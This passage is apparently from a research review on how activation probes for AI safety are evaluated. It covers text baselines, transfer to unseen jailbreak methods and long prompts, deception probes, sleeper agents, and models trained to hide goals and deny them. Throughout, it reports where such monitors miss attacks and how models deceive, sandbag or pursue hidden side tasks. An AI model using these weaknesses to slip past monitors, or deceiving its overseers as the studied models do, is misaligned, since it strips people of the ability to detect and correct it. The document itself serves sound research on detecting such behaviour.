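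When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the runs under a fixed token budget, choosing which tasks to use tokens on worked better than stopping unpromising runs. Stopping runs helped only once the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. By the same logic, a safety team could use a score that only ranks prompts to decide which prompts need an expensive monitor or a human reviewer, but not which response to cut off.

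Bulut applied the same test to activations. He rebuilt a published probe that predicts, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within a problem was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activation, peaked at 0.556. In a separate dataset of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the problem's text or the attempt itself. These results weaken claims that such probes can detect early on how a particular attempt is going, but they don't undermine POISE, whose target is the problem's success rate.

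Scores that don't come from probes also get some of their accuracy from differences between prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests a measure of how far a model's most likely next token leads the second most likely. The measure ranked correct answers above wrong ones in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, and its pooled AUROC was 0.799. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a confidence score for detecting deceptive answers had an AUROC of 0.732. Adding prompts that asked for falsehoods raised it to 0.793.

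Comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt requires prompts that have both, and safety datasets contain few of them. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) makes this comparison, but one of its datasets had only six such training prompts. Sampling each prompt many times, which propensity labels require anyway, would produce more of these prompts.

A probe can also separate types of prompt well while predicting little about the model's output on individual prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with a peak AUROC above 0.70 in six models. On the same prompts, the correlation between the probe's scores and a judge's ratings of how strongly each output expressed a suspicion of being tested was below 0.19 at every layer.

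### Word counts as a baseline

The simplest text baselines count words. A common version, TF-IDF, counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, as a linear probe learns one weight per activation value. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests four inputs: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length alone. It trains and tests all four on the same splits as the probe and uses the strongest as the baseline. The character sequences were strongest, so testing only single words would have given a weaker baseline.

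On many standard datasets, word counts distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones nearly as well as a model's activations do. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer activations for this task, using seven malicious and four benign datasets, and accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how typical each word or short phrase is of either class, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

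Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts, because two methods can reach similar accuracy using different cues. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. They seem to have learned some vocabulary too, since they flagged 40% to 80% of benign prompts that contained alarming words. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate.

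In the training data Wang and colleagues used, phrasing and harmfulness coincided, so a probe could use either to fit the labels. Their experiments therefore support the conclusion that probing detects surface patterns instead of harm only for these training sets. The activations may still hold a better signal that a probe would find if the training data included harmless prompts with the same phrasing as the harmful ones. The labels also recorded which dataset each prompt came from, not what the model did with it.

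Some researchers discard a test when a text baseline does too well. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes an early test that required probes to separate dangerous assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A TF-IDF baseline and a linear probe both solved it, even on a topic family left out of training. The replacement test keeps the requested action the same and changes only whether the user has authorisation for it, so the vocabulary is much less informative.

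A weak text baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks when the same distinctive keywords appear in training and test prompts, and much worse when the test removes those keywords or matches the vocabulary of the two classes. If a probe outperforms TF-IDF on these harder tests, that shows it doesn't depend on particular words, but a text classifier that captures meaning better might also do well on them.

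Activations seem to add more when the label depends on the model's own behaviour. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains probes to predict when a safety classifier's verdict will disagree with the policy it is supposed to apply. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. TF-IDF with the same training procedure caught 7% to 56%, trailing the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. Although TF-IDF used the same text as the classifier, word counts did not reliably predict where the classifier would go wrong.

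A probe's advantage over a text classifier also depends on when the activations are read. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the model reasons, but by a wide margin afterwards. However, the classifier was given only the prompt in both cases, while the later probe could also draw on the reasoning. A fair comparison would train the classifier on the reasoning too.

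### Known features and the best of many layers

Word counts miss some obvious facts about a prompt, such as its difficulty. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four baselines: TF-IDF; simple numerical features, such as length and any year mentioned; those features plus the subject area; and all of these plus a human label for how well known the answer was. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or decline to answer. The table compares the best layer's probe with the strongest baseline.

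| Prediction | Model | Probe accuracy | Best baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline or answer wrongly | Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 82.0% | +7.4 |
| Decline or answer wrongly | Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 67.6% | +16.3 |
| Decline or answer wrongly | Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 93.6% | +2.2 |
| Correct or not | Qwen3-1.7B | 82.4% | 80.0% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | Qwen3-1.7B | 80.5% | 83.0% | −2.5 |

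The correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B is 12.4 points more accurate than always guessing "not correct", which would be right 70.0% of the time, but the baselines account for ten of those points. They account for less of the gain from the probe for declining. Kazei argues that this is expected, because declining is the model's own behaviour, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The difference between the two probes is not general, but where it holds, it would be encouraging for propensity probes, which also predict the model's behaviour. On two other question sets, a correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 and 25 points, compared with 10 and 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A result from one model can therefore overstate or understate how much a probe adds to the baselines for another. Declining for lack of knowledge may also work differently from refusing a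 dangerous request, and Kazei did not test whether the two share a direction.

Small leads need a further check, because taking the best of many layers favours the probe. If 29 probes guessed at random on 100 balanced test prompts, each would have an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of five points, and the best would average about 60% if their guesses were independent. Real layers hold much the same information, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller. Kazei measured this bias by shuffling the labels, refitting every layer and taking the best, as in the main analysis. The best layer then beat a TF-IDF baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one shuffle out of twenty. A one-point lead in this setting could therefore easily be chance, while a lead of 7.4 points is far outside the range seen in the shuffles.

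Choosing the layer within the training data, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, removes the bias. Shuffling labels is still worthwhile because it also exposes other ways a pipeline can produce good scores by chance. Neither method would catch near-duplicate prompts on both sides of a split. Kazei did not keep questions from the same template on the same side of the split, which may have helped the baselines as much as the probes.

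### Holding the task and the time fixed

A baseline measures how far a known feature can go by itself. Matching removes the feature from the comparison altogether. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, did this for robot policies, models that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Their ridge probes predicted a value for each moment of an attempt. In a failed attempt the value was 0 throughout, and in a successful attempt of length T it was

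v_t = 0.99^(T − 1 − t),

which rises to 1 at the final step. A probe could score well on this target by recognising easy tasks, or by detecting how much time has passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore formed pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step whose values differed by at least 0.2. The main probe ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and the average over ten runs with different layers and random seeds was 92.2%.

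Randomly swapping the labels within pairs gave about 50%. This is a weak control because it randomizes which moment counts as better without retraining the probe, so any probe would score about 50%. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels, as Kazei did, does test the fitting procedure.

The matched pairs rule out task and time as explanations, but the camera images still differ in ways anyone can see, such as a plate on the floor. Zhang and colleagues also fitted probes to features from other sources, and the results suggest that much of the signal is in the scene. R² is the share of the target's variance that a probe explains.

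| Features | R², new attempts at known tasks | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (general image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Task identity | about 0 | about 0 |

Features from DINOv2 and CLIP, which never controlled the robot, predict nearly as well as the policy's own. Even a random projection, which combines its inputs using random instead of learned weights, recovers most of the signal. The probe may be very useful for choosing actions, but it mostly detects how the attempt looks from outside. The equivalent test for a language model would be to predict its rate of unsafe responses from another model's activations. If the other model's activations worked as well as its own, the probe would be detecting general properties of the prompt, and nothing specific to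 how the first model responds.

When matching would leave too few pairs, researchers can subtract the effect of a known variable instead. *Goal-Drift Probes* uses linear probes to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will fail at household tasks in a text-based simulation. Three steps before the failure, the probes had an AUROC of 0.989, well above baselines that used the agent's visible behaviour, random projections or permuted labels. The step number could explain part of this if failing runs last longer than successful ones. *Goal-Drift Probes* therefore used linear regression to predict each activation value from the step number and kept only the remainder. The AUROC fell but stayed at or above 0.939 at every layer.

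This rules out a linear effect of step number, though a probe could still track step number if the activations vary with it nonlinearly. It also doesn't control for task difficulty. The same activations identified the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, and some tasks are surely harder than others. The probe worked on task types left out of its training, with a mean AUROC of 0.99, so it had not merely memorised which types fail. But early monitors did poorly within tasks in the experiments of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, so only repeated runs of the same task could show that this probe detects a run going wrong.

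### Random labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, using the activations only to look up which input it has received. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with parts of speech. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can only reproduce them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity:

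| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, the language model they tested, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may do better on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to identify there.

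*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are poor stand-ins for real linguistic tasks because the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the activations come from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise, and selectivity does not isolate either.

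For propensity, a control's random labels have to follow something that recurs across prompts, such as the topic, because no probe could predict a separate random label for each new prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method this way. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer if inserted into a run without reasoning. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate but makes it random which questions succeed. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the difference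 was positive for all 50 probes.

The second control suits unsafe outputs well if topics replace positions. A researcher would shuffle the measured rates among prompts on the same topic, refit the probe, and test it on rates shuffled the same way. Any accuracy that remains comes from topic alone.

### Baselines for a claim about propensity

Consider a study that measures rates of unsafe responses for several hundred harmful requests, with many samples per request, and fits a linear probe at the end of the prompt. None of the probes of unsafe outputs described so far has come with all the comparisons that such a study would need:

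| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The average rate for each topic, from the training prompts | The probe only recognises topics |
| The strongest of several text classifiers, including prompt length, trained on the same rates and splits | The probe only recognises wording |
| A language model fine-tuned on the text, or a probe on a different model's activations | Any good reader of the prompt could predict the rate |
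| The whole procedure, including the choice of layer, repeated with shuffled rates | The score comes from selection or overfitting |
| The correlation between predicted and measured rates within each topic | The probe misses differences between similar prompts |

Researchers need to compute a separate noise ceiling for the correlation within topics. If they also run the probe on part of a response and claim that it predicts which responses will be unsafe, they must add an AUROC computed among responses to the same prompt.

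A probe that predicts less accurately than a text classifier can still be worth using if it takes less compute, and a team that only wants to rank prompts may not care which cues produce the ranking. The cues matter when the prompts change, because average rates of unsafe outputs by topic don't help with topics missing from the training data, and a phrase that marked dangerous requests in one dataset may be common in harmless requests elsewhere.

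## Transfer to new prompts and to unprompted behaviour

Researchers say that a probe generalises if it works on data held out from its training. The kind of data they hold out varies a good deal, and a probe can work on one kind and fail on another.

| What is new in the test | What the probe can still rely on |
|---|---|
| The prompts, but not their source | Topics, phrasing and attack methods from its training data |
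| The topic or dataset | Features that harmful requests share across topics |
| The kind of attack | The underlying requests, if they also appear in the training data |
| Nobody instructed the model to misbehave | Whatever instructed and uninstructed misbehaviour have in common |

Randomly assigning prompts to the training and test sets tests a probe only on new prompts from the same source as its training data. Suppose a dataset applies 10 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the 3,000 prompts for testing. For each test prompt, about 239 training prompts use the same method and about 7 contain the same request. A probe can score well by recognising the method or the request. Thresholds set on such a split, including Ashok and May's conformal ones, also depend on later prompts coming from the same source.

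Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, show how misleading a random split can be. They trained and tested a separate linear probe for deception on random splits of each of ten datasets, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. A probe trained instead on simple facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive averaged 0.689 across the ten datasets. The gap is smaller for malicious prompts. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work in which classifiers' AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary cross-validation.

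### Attacks left out of training

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to label the responses of five open-weight models. They then trained linear and non-linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. Like propensity probes, these probes were trained to predict the model's behaviour, but each label recorded the outcome of a single attempt.

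On a random split that included every method, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing method was typically under 70%, with many probes doing worse than guessing and only a small share exceeding 80%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, for which every type of probe transferred better.

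Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. Success rates also differed greatly between methods, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 40% on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe can therefore predict success by recognising the method, but this does not help with methods it was not trained on.

A probe whose accuracy is worse than guessing may still rank attempts usefully. If a new method shifts every score upwards, the old threshold may label nearly all attempts successful even though the probe ranks them correctly. AUROC would distinguish a bad ranking from a bad threshold, but the held-out results are accuracies. They also come from old models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size today.

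### Better transfer for concept probes

Probes for harmful or risky content have often transferred better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that detect conversations with potentially serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while most of the test data was human-written text, such as medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, and the study discarded ambiguous cases, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

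Google's probes for Gemini show that a concept probe can also fail badly on new kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no jailbreaks, and only one probe was trained on very long prompts. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed and its false alarms on long benign prompts.

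| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Newly disguised attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
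| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which explains why it failed on long prompts. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 1,000 tokens would supply only about 0.1% of the probe's average. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still missed most of these attacks until Kramár and colleagues trained it on long prompts. That training took 22 times the resources. The sliding-window version did nearly as well without training on long prompts. It averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so a harmful passage counts the same however much harmless text surrounds it.

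Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long benign prompts, because they give the probe many more chances to score high by accident. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of the benign ones. No classifier was best on every test, and all of them missed at least a third of the newly disguised attacks in the table.

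### Whether the target or the training data explains the difference

The attention probes missed under 4% of known jailbreaks without being trained on any, while Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on a single new method. This could be because the probes had different targets. A request for help with a cyberattack remains one however it is worded, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on how a particular model responds to a particular wording. The better transfer on Mistral fits this explanation. All five models received the same attacks, so the variety of prompts cannot fully explain the differences in transfer.

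But training a probe to detect a concept is not enough. The linear probe for Gemini had the same target as the attention probes and missed 70% of known jailbreaks. Combining tokens differently fixed most of those misses, and training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's failures on long prompts. Kirch and colleagues trained on only nine methods in their held-out tests, so more varied data might have helped their probes too.

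The tests also differ in difficulty. Every prompt in the jailbreak dataset contained a harmful request, so detecting harmful requests did not help the probes. The same was true in Chan and colleagues' study.

A researcher could separate these explanations by writing harmful and harmless requests in the style of several attack methods and measuring how often the model responds harmfully to each prompt. They would then train a harm probe to predict whether the request is harmful and a propensity probe to predict the measured rate, using the same activations and holding out the same attack methods for both. If only the propensity probe failed on the held-out methods, the cause would be its target. If both failed, the cause would more likely be the training data or the form of the probe. None of these studies makes this comparison, so good transfer by a harm probe is weak evidence that a propensity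 probe would transfer too.

### Aliasing: when two labels coincide

A probe can fail in new situations because its training data did not distinguish the label it was supposed to learn from another one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite.

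| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe on either label therefore produces the same probe, and no test on more ally conversations can show which of the two it detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals the labels are opposites, and swapping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. In rival conversations, therefore,

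AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

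Aliasing does not always lead a probe to the wrong label. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, yet the ally-trained probes still detected the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, ordinary validation did not distinguish between two probes for Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

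The game is much simpler than real deception. The answer is one letter and the prompt states the bit, so a probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in later layers, but no model deceived rivals reliably in that version.

### Reading the instruction instead of the lie

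Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, with the instruction as the label. The instruction and the model's behaviour usually match, so the two labels are partly aliased. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If the instructions are equally common, a detector that reads only the instruction agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

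½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

The first term covers honest instructions, where the detector is right whenever the model doesn't lie, and the second covers deceptive instructions, where it is right whenever the model does. If the model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 90% of the time under deceptive ones, the detector is correct in (0.95 + 0.90)/2, or 92.5%, of cases. But it wrongly flags the 10% of answers under deceptive instructions that are honest, and it misses every lie told under honest instructions. It would also miss every lie in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to deceive.

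Jayabahu checked whether probes trained this way could identify lies within the game. Only two tests had enough of both truthful and false answers to rivals under the deceptive instruction, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

The same arithmetic applies to unsafe outputs. Suppose half the test requests are harmful, and the model gives harmful answers to a share c of those and to none of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests would then correctly predict whether the response was harmful in ½(1 + c) of cases. That is 95% for a model that complies with 90% of harmful requests, and 51% for one that complies with 2%. To distinguish harmful responses from harmful requests, a probe's training data must include plenty of harmful requests that the model refused.

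### Deception with and without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed scenarios, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous scenarios, it gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the response was deceptive. Luikham trained logistic probes on activations from the response or from the last token of the prompt.

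| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.981 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, response | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 |

The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so the near-perfect results in the first two rows may partly reflect detection of the instruction. The 0.918 is more informative because the spontaneous test prompts contained no such instruction, and it shows that some of what the probe learned from instructed deception carried over to them.

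Probes transferred much worse when they had to distinguish types of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it identified 99.5% of honest answers. A probe trained on spontaneous examples and tested on instructed ones recognised at least 92% of each class. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it learns features that also work on the more obvious instructed cases. These results cover only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios.

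The weak result at the end of the prompt matters most for forecasting, because a probe must work there to estimate a propensity before the model responds. An AUROC of 0.604 could mean that the activations contain little information about the coming deception, but an excellent propensity probe could also score this low. If half the scenarios led to deception 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, a probe that predicted every rate exactly would score only 0.60 against single outcomes. Luikham's labels cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but sampling repeated responses to each scenario could.

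A mismatch between training and test data can also raise a detector's false alarm rate. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a detector whose threshold was set to catch a fixed share of lies in a new dataset could flag an impractically large share of truthful answers.

### Labels that depend on other situations

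Testing transfer to unprompted deception requires correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. One transcript is rarely enough to show that a model is being strategically deceptive, because the label depends on what the model would do in other situations. They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Finding out would require observing what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical.

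In one of the best-known results on transfer, Anthropic trained linear probes on generic exchanges in which an assistant says whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes predicted, with AUROCs above 0.99, when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger, would misbehave. The training exchanges contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. But Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents are deceiving strategically or just executing a conditioned response. If their behaviour is a conditioned response, the result may not carry over to a model that starts deceiving without such training.

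A second difficulty is that a model may make false statements as part of a role-play. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would count its false statement as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to mislead a real person.

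A prompt may also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. But Gemini gave up the benchmark's fictional roles almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. If the prompt has changed what Gemini believes, it is not lying when it says it is Qwen.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find limits to each:

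- Labels taken from the model's written reasoning miss deception that the model never writes down.
- Training a model to hold a known belief still leaves the researcher to check whether it holds that belief in the test situation.
- Cases from real use have more possible explanations than constructed ones.
- A detector trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception.

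They also suggest specifying concrete behaviours for a detector to catch in current models, which suits propensity probes. A judge can check whether an agent altered a test file without deciding what the agent believed, so V(x) is well defined even if the motive is unclear. But for deception, the judge's score s(x, y) depends on the model's beliefs, and repeated sampling will not correct a mistaken assumption about them.

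### Detecting falsehoods with broader training data

Another workaround is to detect statements that the model believes are false, without judging its intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Half of its training examples contain a false statement, which usually contradicts a fact given earlier in the conversation, so a reader can usually determine the label from the text alone. The dataset has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, ranging from simple questions to records of agents using tools.

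They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of 14 scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The probes improved steadily as the training set grew to about 153,000 examples. Every smaller training set drew equally on all 28 groups, so this experiment did not test the effect of variety.

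Linear probes did about as well as more complex probes on most of the larger models, but not on Kimi K3, where an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and two more complex probes scored 0.98. The agents had received instructions to carry out the side tasks. A probe that detected only the instruction would not get a perfect score, because steps before the agent began the side task counted as innocent, but detecting it would still help to separate these runs from honest ones.

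Some of their other tests involved no instruction to lie. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes distinguished false from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Only clear-cut answers were kept. Some questions may also produce false answers more often than others, in which case a probe could score higher by detecting which question was asked.

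Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that had been trained in other ways to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models but only 0.63 for the worst. Their median was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 of a simpler method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that it lied, so the probes added little here.

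One of these models promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. A propensity estimate should also differ between these contexts, since the model steers only business customers towards the provider. But a developer who tested only the free version would not learn about the promotion.

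*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026) divides misbehaviour into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them in automatically generated conversations. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and deliberate underperformance, the probes matched a strong language-model judge, with an AUROC of 0.935 on new benchmarks. The tests combine deliberately elicited misbehaviour with natural benign conversations, so differences in style between the two may contribute to the score.

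In all these tests, the probes detect misbehaviour in something the model has already written or done. The results are evidence that probes used for monitoring transfer to uninstructed behaviour, but they don't show that a probe could predict the rate of that behaviour from the prompt.

### Adapting a probe to its intended use

Developers who know which behaviour worries them can train a probe specifically for it. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes in different ways. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Using the best of their instructions for each type of deception raised the mean AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797. They chose those instructions using the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for these probes. A single probe chosen on separate validation data reached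 0.721.

Changing the text at the point where the probe reads activations can also improve transfer. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input. On datasets left out of training, this raised the mean AUROC by 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC was already close to the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The instruction seems to make the activations for malicious prompts from different sources more alike.

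Another option is to send uncertain cases to a language model, which usually handles unfamiliar input better. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in the estimates was large.

The most direct remedy for poor transfer is to add labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used. For the high-stakes probes, 32 examples noticeably improved performance, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 examples. For a propensity probe, 32 prompts with 100 responses each would require 3,200 responses, which most teams could generate. For very rare behaviour, the team would also need importance sampling or prompts chosen to produce more unsafe responses.

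## What happens to a fixed probe when the model is trained further

A probe can stop working when the model changes, even on familiar prompts. Developers fine-tune, compress and replace their models. Each of these changes can alter the activations that the fixed probe takes as input, as well as the model's response to the same prompt.

### Three changes in a two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Harmless prompts scatter around the point (0, 0) and harmful requests around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses the first coordinate as its score and flags any prompt that scores above 1. It flags 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless prompts, and its AUROC is 0.92. Suppose also that the model gives harmful answers to 60% of the harmful requests.

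Further training can rotate the direction that separates the two groups. A rotation of 60° moves the harmful requests to (1, 1.73). They are as far from the harmless prompts as before, but the probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1. In general, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the gap along the probe's direction by cos θ. A probe refitted to the new activations would again have an AUROC of 0.92.

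Training can also shift the scores. If it lowers the first coordinate of every activation by 1.5, all the scores drop equally. Their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.92, but at the old threshold the probe now flags only 31% of harmful requests.

Finally, training can change how the model responds to a given activation. If it alters only the layers after the one the probe reads, the probe's scores will stay the same no matter how much the model's behaviour changes.

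| State of the model | AUROC for harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| Rotation of 30° | 0.89 | 77% | 16% | 60% |
| Rotation of 60° | 0.76 | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Scores shifted by −1.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 1% | 60% |
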